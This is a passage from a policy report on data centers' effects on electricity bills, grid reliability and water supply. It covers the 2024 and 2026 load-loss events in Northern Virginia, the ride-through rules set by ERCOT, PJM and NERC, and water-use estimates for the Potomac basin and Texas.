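The minimum bill protects households only while the data center's owner can pay it. At $70,000 per megawatt a year, the bill comes to $1.4 million per megawatt over twenty years. A deposit of $50,000 per megawatt would cover less than nine months of payments, whereas Dominion's collateral requirement in Virginia starts at $1.5 million per megawatt. The March draft called for additional security where a project needed wider network upgrades, which would narrow the gap. If a company with no other assets fails,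 the other customers in the pool pay its share of the lines until another customer takes over the capacity.

The competitive part of a household's electric bill, which covers energy, could change more than the regulated part, which includes transmission. For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, a $10 per megawatt-hour increase in the wholesale price adds about $10 to the monthly bill once its contract runs out. That's slightly more than the household would pay for new lines built for data centers that never arrive. If the data centers do arrive but power plants don't keep up, households could save a dollar or two on transmission and pay much more for energy. Senate Bill 6 does little to prevent such a shortage beyond its rules for emergencies and for data centers' deals with existing power plants.

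So far, there is little direct evidence of how data centers have affected Texas bills. The Berkeley and Brattle study of state prices covers 2019 to 2024, before Texas committed to the 765-kilovolt lines. The July proposal would require investor-owned delivery companies to report each December how much revenue they collect from each class of customer. Those reports would at least show whether households' share of regulated charges is rising or falling.

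## The July 2024 data center disconnection in Northern Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, data centers in Dominion's part of PJM abruptly stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid and switched to backup power. Grid operators had no warning. The grid had too much power for a few minutes, so buying more capacity would not have prevented the incident.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

The main account is NERC's January 2025 incident review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. It gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized network that covers most of the eastern United States, but PJM places the event in Dominion's zone.

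At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor, which diverts surges into the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit, or fault. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. Because many faults are temporary, the switches then tried to reconnect the line, three times at each end. The arrestor was still broken, so every attempt caused another fault.

| Voltage dip | Time (p.m.) | Seconds after the first | Duration | Cause |
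|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7:00:23.4 | 0 | 42 milliseconds | Arrestor fails |
| 2 | 7:00:23.9 | 0.5 | 66 milliseconds | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 7:00:39.2 | 15.9 | 58 milliseconds | First end tries again |
| 4 | 7:00:44.6 | 21.3 | 50 milliseconds | Second end tries again |
| 5 | 7:01:39.6 | 76.2 | 66 milliseconds | First end, last attempt |
| 6 | 7:01:45.0 | 81.7 | 59 milliseconds | Second end, last attempt |

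During each fault, voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The six dips together lasted about a third of a second, and the line's protective equipment worked correctly every time.

The data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected all 1,500 MW. About 1,260 MW of that load dropped off at the third voltage dip.

Frequency, which US grids keep close to 60 hertz, rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level. The 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours because someone had to reconnect most of those sites by hand.

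### Why the data centers left together

Servers can't tolerate even a brief loss of power, so a data center has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that takes over as soon as the grid voltage drops. Most UPSs run the servers on batteries during the dip and switch them back to the grid once the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS instead uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the site back to the grid manually.

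Most of the July 2024 loss came from another feature, which counts voltage dips. If the controls at these sites detect a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute, they move the site to backup power and keep it there. The NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* calls this "3 strikes you're out" (Bauer, 2025).

The counter makes sense for a single data center because UPS batteries last only a short time, and several dips in a row may mean that a longer outage is coming. But a dip reaches every site in the area at almost the same moment, so all the sites set to disconnect after three dips do so together. A load of 1,260 MW is equivalent to 42 data centers of 30 MW each. Independent breakdowns would almost never disconnect all 42 in the same second, but one broken arrestor was enough to disconnect that much load because the sites had the same setting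 and were on the same network.

Limiting the power line's switches to one reconnection attempt might also have prevented most of the loss. The first attempt caused the second dip, so there would have been only two dips if the switches had stopped there. With only one attempt, though, a line with a temporary fault would be more likely to stay out of service. NERC advises grid companies to consider data centers when they set up automatic reconnection.

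### Why a loss of load is dangerous

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use. Frequency falls when a large plant fails, because the remaining generators slow down, and rises when load disappears, because the generators speed up. Generators disconnect to avoid damage if frequency moves too far in either direction, so a large enough loss of load can cause a shortage of generation and a blackout. Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but according to NERC they have not planned for losing this much load at once.

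When some data centers disconnect, the change in voltage can also cause others to disconnect, as happened in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, the day after BNEF published its forecast. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and 2,970 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid. The resulting voltage rise caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Dominion put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these two figures, perhaps because some load had already returned. PJM restored the balance between generation and load in nine minutes, within the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

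That was two and a half times the July 2024 loss. (Another 1,500 MW had dropped off in the same zone in February 2025.) PJM said in August that the grid's reliability had not been significantly affected. In November, while seeking approval for new rules, PJM (2026) described "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid." The stronger wording helps PJM's case, but the trend supports it.

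### Comparable events in Texas

ERCOT is more vulnerable to a loss of load of the same size because it has few connections to other grids and must absorb most of the imbalance itself. On December 7, 2022, faults near Odessa in West Texas cut load by about 1,600 MW. Frequency rose to 60.235 hertz and took twelve and a half minutes to return to normal (Conto, 2025, *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs*). The rise was five times as large as in July 2024, although the loss of load was only slightly larger.

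Oil and gas facilities accounted for about 420 MW of the load lost at Odessa, compared with about 162 MW from ten large electronic loads, the category that includes data centers and crypto mines. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that a breaker failed and one fault lasted a third of a second, several times longer than usual. Almost any kind of equipment may shut down in a voltage dip that long.

Electronic loads also drop out during ordinary faults. ERCOT (2025) found 24 such drops of more than 100 MW between November 2023 and May 2025, all at crypto mines. The largest was 432 MW, just over half of the power the affected sites had been drawing.

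### How much load ERCOT can lose at once

To find its limit, ERCOT simulated a sudden loss of load on the grid as it had been at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, the most limiting case its engineers had found in past operating data. They considered both inertia and how much the plants and batteries running at the time could reduce their output in response to high frequency. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, and it slows changes in frequency. When wind and solar output is high, inertia is low but there is plenty of output to cut, so the worst case combined moderate inertia with very little room to cut. The simulation assumed that none of the lost load came back.

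ERCOT's limit was 2,600 MW in October 2025 (ERCOT, 2025) and is now 3,200 MW. ERCOT had said it would repeat the study with newer grid conditions. New batteries may explain part of the increase, since batteries provided only 582 MW of the possible reduction in the original case. Even the higher limit is below what Northern Virginia lost in July 2026.

ERCOT's June notice, *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), lists four groups of large loads that could each lose more than 3,200 MW after a single disturbance. It puts the potential loss from two groups in West Texas at 5,438 and 5,914 MW. These simulations assume that every site draws its full approved capacity. If the sites drew 40% to 50% of it, like the older ones that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, the larger group would lose about 2,400 to 3,000 MW, which is below the 3,200 MW limit. ERCOT says all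 four groups now operate below that limit, but it may restrict their use if that changes.

Data centers' share of annual electricity use is a poor guide to the risk from sudden disconnections. They used only about 5% of ERCOT's electricity in 2025, and BNEF forecasts a higher share for PJM than for ERCOT, yet ERCOT is less able to absorb a sudden loss of demand. The danger depends on how many megawatts respond to the same fault in the same way. These events also don't show up in annual energy figures. If the 1,260 MW in Virginia stayed off for four hours, the grid delivered about 5 gigawatt-hours less, or 0.004% of the state's yearly use.

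The risk can also limit how much power plants generate. Suppose the lines out of a region can carry 5,000 MW, and a 1,000 MW data center inside it could suddenly disconnect. The power it was using would then flow out over those lines, so the operator must keep exports to 4,000 MW beforehand. *Engaging with Large Loads*, from the grid engineers' association ESIG, reports that ERCOT has already lowered some operating limits for this reason, which restricts generation in the affected areas.

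ERCOT has proposed making 3,200 MW a formal planning limit. Under the proposal, planners would first look for a transmission solution costing less than $200 million (Huang, 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*). If they found none, ERCOT could give new large loads less power in connection studies or restrict them in daily operation. Clusters of data centers could therefore face limits even if Texas has enough power plants.

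Under a separate rule, already in force for newer projects, a single fault can directly cut off no more than 1,000 MW of load. ERCOT's preliminary method counts that loss toward the 3,200 MW limit. If a fault would cut off an 800 MW site, the other sites nearby could together lose no more than 2,400 MW.

### Texas's ride-through requirements

Ride-through is a facility's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The Texas commission approved ERCOT's requirements for large data centers and crypto mines on July 9, 2026, and they took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the minimum times for each voltage level:

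| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No time limit |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

The longest dip in July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so the rule would have required a site to ride through all six. The rule also bans counters that disconnect a site solely because of repeated dips it should ride through. Equipment that needs a counter is exempt from the ban, but the site must still be able to stay connected through six dips in 90 seconds. The six dips in July 2024 occurred within 82 seconds.

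When voltage falls below 80%, servers can briefly run on batteries, as long as the site returns to at least 90% of its previous draw within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that uses a scheme to transfer load to backup power has only half a second. Battery systems that return automatically are well suited to these limits, while rotary systems that need a manual return would not comply.

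#### Operators' objections

Data center operators set their controls to disconnect from the grid early to protect their equipment and keep it running. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and servers can't run for long without cooling. In March, the Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) opposed adopting the rule quickly without "a much more substantiated, engineered solution." ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) responded to the coalition's request for separate treatment of cooling equipment. The final rule lets cooling equipment shut down when voltage falls below 35%. Until 2028, it also lets a site disconnect to protect sensitive equipment if voltage stays above 108% for five seconds.

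Cost is another objection. An industry representative said compliance would cost her members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $250 million to $500 million for a 500 MW site, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. ERCOT maintains that modern power systems can meet the requirements, which suggests that new data centers should face lower costs than those that have to replace equipment. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large power users, argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers and proposed changing the "requirements" to "guidance." The dispute could still end up in court.

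As a concession, ERCOT's rule exempts sites that were operating or had approval to energize by November 14, 2025, along with some that had signed agreements and met other conditions by then. The exemption spares owners an expensive refit, but it covers most of the sites that create the risk today. ERCOT may ask exempt sites to use less power at times, according to its *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026).

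A covered site that fails to ride through has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can disconnect the site sooner if it poses an imminent risk.

ERCOT also considered fixes on the grid, but Huang reports that new transmission equipment would not be effective for most of the faults ERCOT tested, and that a new reserve to reduce generation quickly would not solve the problem. That leaves changes to the data centers' own equipment and settings as the most promising fix.

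### Federal standards in late 2026

NERC's mandatory standards apply to power plant owners and grid companies but not yet to data centers, so NERC began with alerts to the companies it already oversees. It issued a Level 2 alert in September 2025, according to EPRI, and a Level 3 alert in May 2026. NERC (2026) says the Level 3 alert covers how grid companies model, study, monitor and operate with large computing loads. *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a plan to register some data center companies as "Computational Load Entities," which would bring them under NERC's standards.

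On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) made NERC's voluntary schedule binding. NERC must file its first standards by December 31, 2026, and FERC expects the registration rules by the same date. A plan for further standards is due by March 1, 2027.

NERC (2026) drafted three new standards covering connection studies and computer models, operating data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment. In *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, Walton (2026) reported in October that the standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reported on December 2 that NERC and PJM had each submitted proposals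 to FERC in November.

NERC's first standards should help grid companies predict a disconnection like the one in July 2024, but they do not set minimum ride-through requirements, so data centers would not have to stay connected. PJM expects those requirements in 2027. According to a NERC presentation posted by ERCOT (2026), the first phase leaves out technical details that are still changing or may need to differ between regions.

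In September, PJM's head of system operations, David Souder, called the repeated disconnections "unsustainable" (PJM, 2026). On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements for sites of 50 MW or more, starting January 16, 2027. Unlike Texas, PJM would include existing data centers, which would have a year to comply.

PJM serves about 10 GW of these large computing loads and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. About 38% of the existing load disconnected in July 2026, and the same share of 40 GW would be about 15 GW. That estimate is probably too high, because new data centers will be more spread out and PJM wants them to meet the requirements before they connect. But a rule that applies only to new sites would not cover the 3,800 MW that disconnected in July 2026.

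## Water use in Northern Virginia and Texas

BloombergNEF's free summary of the July 2026 forecast doesn't mention water. The available figures come from water utilities, a river commission and university researchers. They show that data centers use a small share of each state's water over a year, but some need a great deal of water from local systems on the hottest days.

Withdrawal is the water a data center takes from a utility, river or well. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because the water evaporates. A household returns most of its water through the sewer, while a data center with evaporative cooling sends most of its water into the air.

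### How cooling uses water

Almost all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how a series of loops moves that heat out of the building. Air or liquid carries it away from the servers, a loop of chilled water often carries it out of the computer room, and outdoor equipment releases it.

Most of the water is lost outdoors. In an open cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of air, and some of it evaporates, carrying away heat. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates, and also has to drain the tower regularly because evaporation leaves minerals behind.

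Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, which can be misleading because the liquid around the chips may circulate for years while a tower outside evaporates other water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana data center that recirculates its server coolant but has still secured 8 million gallons a day for outdoor cooling in very hot weather. Filling the closed loops takes little water. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data center takes about as much as three to eight homes use indoors in a year.

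Dry coolers avoid evaporation by blowing outside air over pipes of coolant. They work best when the coolant is hot. If servers can accept coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler is enough until the outside air reaches about 40°C (104°F). Many new AI servers may be able to run at this temperature, which would reduce the need for water. Some operators use dry coolers for most of the year and spray water into the incoming air on hot days.

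#### Water at the power plant

Dry cooling usually takes more electricity than evaporative cooling, and many power plants evaporate water to generate electricity. This indirect water use can occur far from the data center. In *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, Alston, Love and Haider (2026) modeled a Michigan data center with 200 MW of computing equipment and worked out which power plants would supply it each hour.

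| Cooling method | Electricity per year | Water consumed on site | Water consumed at power plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller | 3.08 TWh | 1.70 billion gallons | 1.18 billion gallons | 2.89 billion gallons |
| Air-cooled chiller | 4.06 TWh | 0.06 billion gallons | 1.56 billion gallons | 1.62 billion gallons |
| Hybrid of outside air and water | 2.76 TWh | 0.85 billion gallons | 1.05 billion gallons | 1.90 billion gallons |

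Air cooling cut on-site water use by 97%, but total water use, including off-site use, fell by only 44%. Electricity use rose by 32%.

The 32% is probably too high for a modern site. Alston and colleagues chose the least efficient values for both chillers, so their air-cooled data center uses 2.3 times as much electricity as its computers do. The large operators that Han and colleagues surveyed use 1.08 to 1.46 times as much. One company runs two data centers in Nevada, and the ratio over the year was only 6% to 10% higher at the one that relied mainly on dry cooling. The difference grows in hot weather. Technology companies say that water cooling can cut electricity use by 25% to 35%, especially in summer, when many grids are short of power.

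### From kilowatt-hours to gallons

The usual measure of on-site use is liters consumed per kilowatt-hour of computing. For a data center whose computers draw a steady 100 MW, the energy use is:

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh

Han and colleagues use a rate of 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling:

876 million kWh × 1.2 liters = 1,051 million liters, or about 278 million gallons a year

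If 75% of the water evaporates, the data center has to withdraw about 370 million gallons a year, or 1 million gallons a day.

The indirect part needs two more numbers. Suppose the whole site uses 1.11 times as much electricity as its computers, the average for the largest technology companies in the same study. The Michigan results imply that power plants consume about 1.45 liters per kilowatt-hour. The calculation is then:

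876 million kWh × 1.11 × 1.45 liters = 1,410 million liters, or about 370 million gallons a year

Even this water-cooled site causes more water consumption at power plants than at its own cooling towers. Its indirect water consumption would be lower on a grid with more wind power.

The result depends heavily on the on-site rate, and the averages for the 12 companies in the survey ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, the same 100 MW of computers would consume 14 million to 315 million gallons a year on site.

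### What the meters show in Northern Virginia

Loudoun County has the best local data because one utility, Loudoun Water, serves most of its data centers. Green Risks (2026), an environmental blog, reports that the data centers use 952 million gallons of drinking water a year, plus about 90% of the utility's 697 million gallons of reclaimed water. The total is about 1.6 billion gallons a year, or 4.3 million gallons a day. The blog gives the 697 million gallons as a daily figure, but it must be annual because the whole Washington area uses less than that on a peak summer day.

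Reclaimed water is treated wastewater that is clean enough for cooling but not for drinking. Loudoun Water laid its first pipes for it in 2010. The utility delivered 736 million gallons in 2024, according to an earlier version of its *Reclaimed Water Program* page, and more than 750 million in 2025, according to the current one. The blog's figures are therefore probably a few years old.

About 40% of the data centers' water in those figures is reclaimed, and the share may not rise much. Loudoun Water grants new connections at its sole discretion and warns that limited supply and pipe capacity may rule them out. In its *Reclaimed Water Policy Updates* (2025), the utility told developers about a revised policy.

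For the wider area, Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn* gives nearly 2 billion gallons in 2023, of which Loudoun accounted for about 900 million.

#### Most sites use little

Average water use doesn't show how much data centers differ. JLARC found in its 2024 study that most used about as much water as a large office building or less, while a few used far more.

Local figures fit that finding. The average data center building in Prince William County used 13,600 gallons a day in 2023, with a maximum of 102,000, according to Prince William Water. The average is about what 100 homes use indoors. Royal Examiner reports that only one of the 11 data centers in Henrico County, near Richmond, is among the county's ten largest water users. Apartment complexes and hospitals use the most.

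The differences come mainly from the type of cooling. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB), which studies the river's water supply for Washington and the surrounding states, found that about 40% of the facilities in the basin rely entirely on air cooling. According to its report, *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026), sites average between 100 and 1,600 gallons a day per megawatt, and an evaporatively cooled site can reach 8,500 on a peak day.

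### The Potomac in summer

The Potomac provides three quarters of the water for the Washington area's three main utilities, which supply 5 million people. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB) estimates that data centers in the area consume about 4 million gallons a day on average. That estimate may be slightly high, because the commission's own averages (5,400 MW of data centers, 800 gallons a day per megawatt, and 75% of that water evaporating) give 3.2 million gallons a day for the whole basin.

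Data centers account for only 1% of water withdrawals in the Washington area but 9% of consumption, and up to 12% in summer. Their share of consumption is higher because they evaporate about three quarters of their water, while public water customers nationwide consume about 12% of theirs on average.

On a peak day, data centers consume about 15 million gallons, nearly four times their average. Regional demand also rises in summer, from an average of about 400 million gallons a day to 600 million in August, according to Green Risks' *Water Impacts of Data Centers in the Potomac River Basin* (2025), a summary of an ICPRB talk. The Potomac is also lowest then. In WTOP's *Study*, ICPRB's director, Michael Nardolilli, calls this combination "a perfect storm of conditions."

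ICPRB's medium scenario for 2050 shows a large increase:

| Consumption in million gallons a day | 2025 average | 2025 peak | 2050 average | 2050 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington area | 4 | 15 | 22 | More than 80 |
| Upstream of the area's intakes | Less than 0.1 | 0.3 | 5 | 17 |

Upstream water use matters more than its volume suggests, because water that evaporates there never reaches the intakes. Reclaimed water doesn't solve this, because an upstream data center that evaporates treated wastewater still reduces the river's flow if a plant would otherwise have returned that water to the river. Virginia Conservation Network's *Safeguarding Water Supplies* warns that clusters of such sites could cut return flows by 60% at peak times. The network campaigns for stricter rules, and its figure describes a bad case rather than a typical summer.

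ICPRB based its 2050 projection on a PJM forecast in which load in Dominion's area grows by 135%. If data centers are about 30% of that load now and account for all of the growth, their demand would rise 5.5-fold. Their projected water use in the Washington area also rises 5.5-fold, from 4 to 22 million gallons a day. ICPRB therefore seems to assume almost no change in water use per megawatt over 25 years, which is pessimistic given the shift to warmer coolant. If use per megawatt fell by 5% a year, the 2050 average would be about 6 million gallons a day. PJM's load forecast is also uncertain.

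#### Annual totals and pipe sizes

A utility has to build treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. A data center that uses almost no water for most of the year can therefore still need a large connection. These are figures for 100 MW of computers, based on rates from Han and colleagues:

| Cooling method | Liters per kWh over the year | Gallons consumed per year | Daily capacity the utility must reserve |
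|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | 1.2 | 278 million | 2.5 million gallons |
| Dry coolers with water on hot days (an Iowa site) | 0.19 | 44 million | 1.0 million gallons |

The second site consumes 84% less water over the year but needs only 60% less capacity. A company can therefore accurately report a large reduction in annual water use while the capacity the local utility must provide falls by much less.

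Data centers served by Loudoun Water withdrew up to 10.9 million gallons in a day in 2024. Han and colleagues estimate that the peak would have been 20 to 50 million gallons if all of them had used evaporative cooling. In 2022, Loudoun Water could treat 70 million gallons of drinking water a day and peak demand was 41 million, so the spare capacity might not have been enough for all of them to use evaporative cooling.

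Loudoun's low water use is thus partly a result of limited water capacity, and it increases demand on the grid. As a rough illustration, suppose the air-cooled 40% of facilities in the Potomac basin account for 40% of the 5,400 MW. If evaporative cooling cut their electricity use by 25% to 35% on hot days, as the technology companies say it can, it would save 540 to 760 MW, or up to 3% of the summer peak in Dominion's area. This is probably an overestimate, because evaporation cools less effectively in humid Virginia than in a dry climate.

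Loudoun Water's *Data Centers and Impacts of Water Supply* is more confident about the future. The utility says its reclaimed water and its program to store water in old quarries have kept it ahead of growth. Quarry storage is a sensible way to prepare for summer, since a utility can fill the quarry when the river is high, but it doesn't help a neighborhood where the pipes are too small.

#### The 2026 drought

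Drought tested water supplies only mildly in the summer of 2026. The regional council of governments declared a Drought Watch on June 3, though the Potomac still had an adequate supply, according to the Town of Leesburg's *Drought Watch* (2026). By August 31, conservation measures were in place at 510 of Virginia's 1,053 community water systems, covering 58% of the people on such systems. Only 43 systems, serving less than 1%, had mandatory restrictions, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *2026 Drought Dashboard* (2026).

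In a worse drought, utilities would have to decide what to ask of data centers. Henrico County includes industrial users in its mandatory restrictions and expects them to cut uses such as irrigation and extra cleaning. Cooling is harder to cut because an evaporatively cooled data center needs the most water in hot, dry weather. It could switch to dry cooling if it has the equipment, but it would then draw more power during a heat wave.

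### Estimates for Texas

Nobody has published a metered total of water use by Texas data centers, so the main figures come from models. The Houston Advanced Research Center (HARC), a nonprofit, produced the most widely quoted estimates. HARC's *Texas Data Center Boom Could Consume Up to 161 Billion Gallons* (2026) summarizes its latest white paper. The other major study is COMPASS's *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a University of Texas white paper. Austin Journal's *University of Texas study examines future water use by data centers* reports the study's results.

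| Study | Year | Water use | Share of state water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARC, earlier version | 2025 | 49 billion gallons | Not given |
| HARC, earlier version | 2030 | 399 billion gallons | 6.6% |
| HARC, January 2026 | Present | 25 billion gallons | 0.4% |
| HARC, January 2026 | 2030 | 29 to 161 billion gallons | Up to 2.7% |
| COMPASS | Present | Not given | Less than 1% |
| COMPASS | 2040 | Not given | 3% to 9% |

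Texas Scorecard reported the earlier HARC figures, which still circulate. HARC later halved its estimate of current use, and The Texas Tribune (2025) was using the lower number by September 2025. The data centers hadn't changed, so the revision must reflect different data or methods.

HARC's percentages imply that Texas uses about 6 trillion gallons of water a year. At that level, the COMPASS range for 2040 works out to 180 to 540 billion gallons. The two studies are closer than they look because COMPASS includes ten more years of growth. The low end of its range is slightly above the high end of HARC's.

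#### Why the range is so wide

The results of both studies depend on how many data centers developers build, how they cool them and which power plants supply them. Mondaq notes that HARC's total includes water used at power plants as well as for on-site cooling. That total will therefore be much higher than a utility's meter readings, which cover only the site, and the gap does not reflect how efficient the data centers are.

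Masanet combined the extremes of published assumptions and estimated that data centers nationwide could consume between 66 billion and 1.5 trillion liters of water on site in 2030. The range is this wide because it multiplies a roughly twofold uncertainty in electricity use by an elevenfold uncertainty in water use per kilowatt-hour.

EPRI's figures suggest that Texas data centers could use roughly 63 to 131 TWh of electricity in 2030. If HARC's scenarios assumed about the same range, its low case would imply 1.7 liters of water per kilowatt-hour and its high case 4.7 liters, including water used by power plants. Water intensity would then account for more of HARC's range than the number of data centers. This is only a reconstruction, since HARC may have used different electricity figures.

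HARC's estimate of current use looks rather high by the same test. Its 25 billion gallons, divided by the 25.2 TWh that Rosenberg and colleagues estimated for ERCOT's data centers in 2025, is about 3.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is slightly more than the Michigan model gives for its most water-intensive cooling method. The difference could be because Texas is hotter, and HARC may count more data centers, but a lower figure would also be plausible.

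Power plants probably account for most of data centers' water consumption. The International Energy Agency attributes about two thirds of that consumption to electricity generation and a quarter to on-site cooling, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. If the same shares hold in Texas, its data centers consume about 7 billion gallons a year on site. At the average rate that Han and colleagues found for large technology companies, they would consume closer to 3 billion. Either way, on-site use is about 0.1% or less of the state's total.

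Power plants' share of water use could fall. Wind turbines consume no water, solar panels need very little, and simple gas turbines, unlike steam plants, need no cooling water. If wind and solar supply much of the growth in Texas, water use at power plants will grow more slowly than the data centers' electricity use. The gas plants that developers plan to build on site could raise or lower the share, depending on their type.

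### Local supply and the state water plan

Margaret Cook, who led HARC's study, concedes that data centers' share of water use "may not feel like it's a whole lot at the state level," according to the San Marcos Daily Record. But water elsewhere in the state is of little use to a dry town, because moving it long distances, such as from Houston to West Texas, is rarely practical.

The strain on local water supplies therefore depends heavily on where data centers are built. *Thirsty Data* (Cook, 2025) counted 407 data centers in Texas in April 2025, including 190 in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, 54 in San Antonio, 47 in Austin and 39 in Houston. Only 49 were in West Texas, where developers now plan some very large sites. In a hot climate, 100 MW of computers with evaporative cooling can need more than 5 million gallons of water on a peak day, as much as 36,000 homes use indoors. A large city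 might be able to supply that much, but many small towns could not. Data centers there would have to use dry cooling or bring in water from another source, such as brackish groundwater.

The State Water Plan, the main tool for funding water projects in Texas, doesn't account for future data center growth. HARC calls this a "blind spot" and attributes it to the plan's reliance on historical data. Cook contrasts the plan with ERCOT's process for large power requests. Cities have to negotiate with technology companies one at a time, often without knowing how much water similar sites use. In 2025 Texas legislators approved billions of dollars for water infrastructure and conservation, but that funding will be less useful if planners don't know where demand will be.

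Planners can't take water demand directly from ERCOT's queue either. At Northern Virginia's average of 800 gallons a day per megawatt, the 498 GW of requests would need about 400 million gallons a day. The 65 GW that ERCOT has provisionally accepted as the most advanced would need 52 million. If a city built for the larger figure, its residents could end up paying for unused pipes, just as Texans could end up paying for unused power lines.

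### Reporting and permit rules

Public data on water use at individual sites are scarce. Many large operators don't disclose these figures, and some may not have them. Broadband Breakfast cites a 2021 survey in which only 10% of operators tracked water use across all their facilities.

Virginia's Senate Bill 553, passed in 2026, will lead to public reports on data centers' water use beginning in 2027, according to the Virginia Conservation Network. In 2024, JLARC had suggested that legislators expressly allow local governments to ask for water estimates before approving a data center. Annual totals alone would not show most of the problem, and ICPRB wants daily data.

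Virginia and its neighbors regulate heavy consumption of water from the Potomac, including by requiring users to offset it when the river is low. These rules apply only to users that take water directly from the river. Data centers in the basin buy water from public utilities and hold no withdrawal permits, so the rules don't cover them, however much they evaporate. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB) recommends extending low-flow requirements to utilities' large customers.

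In Texas, Senate Bill 6's disclosure rule covers grid requests, but Governor Abbott's audit also covers water use and could produce the first broad set of figures for planned sites. HARC wants large industrial users to report their expected water and electricity use regularly. In July, HARC and several environmental groups published *Balancing the Water Needs of Data Centers and Large Water Users* (2026), a set of proposals for the 2027 legislative session on transparency, planning and making large users pay their share.

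Officials across the country have introduced more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water use since January 2025, by Masanet's count.

Water utilities already have some bargaining power, because a data center can't open without a water connection. In Leesburg, in Loudoun County, a technology company agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements to secure about 640,000 gallons a day. The deal resembles Virginia's new up-front payments for substations, except that the town could negotiate it directly.

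### Farms, lawns and golf courses

Defenders of data centers often point out that farms, lawns and golf courses use far more water, which is true at state scale. Data centers use less than 1% of the water in Texas, even with power plants included, while manufacturing uses about 7%. Nationally, crop irrigation accounts for 43% of all water withdrawals.

The lawn comparison also holds in the Washington area, at least for now. Regional demand is about 200 million gallons a day higher in August than the annual average, and much of the increase goes to lawns, pools and other outdoor uses. Data centers consume about 11 million gallons more on their peak day than on an average day, roughly 5% of the regional increase. If ICPRB's projection for 2050 is right, that difference would grow to almost 60 million gallons, more than a quarter of today's summer increase, and the comparison would be much weaker.

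Han and colleagues object that many of these comparisons mix different kinds of water. Golf courses get about 10% or less of their water from drinking supplies, and the large figures for hamburgers include rain that falls on fields of cattle feed. Most data centers use treated water from a public system. A farmer who pumps from a well doesn't use a town's treatment capacity, so cutting irrigation wouldn't free any of that capacity for a data center. The objection is weaker where the farm and the town draw on the same river or aquifer, because water that one saves is then available to the other.

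Data centers' share of water use varies more locally than at the state level. Prince William County (2024) reports that data centers accounted for 1.4% of average demand on Prince William's water system in 2023 but 6.0% of maximum demand. The county had 44 more data center applications pending. Han and colleagues describe a planned data center in a small Virginia town that could draw up to 8 million gallons a day, reportedly about 30 times as much as the town's largest current user, a bottling plant. The town expects the data center's operator to pay the roughly $300 million cost of the new water supply.
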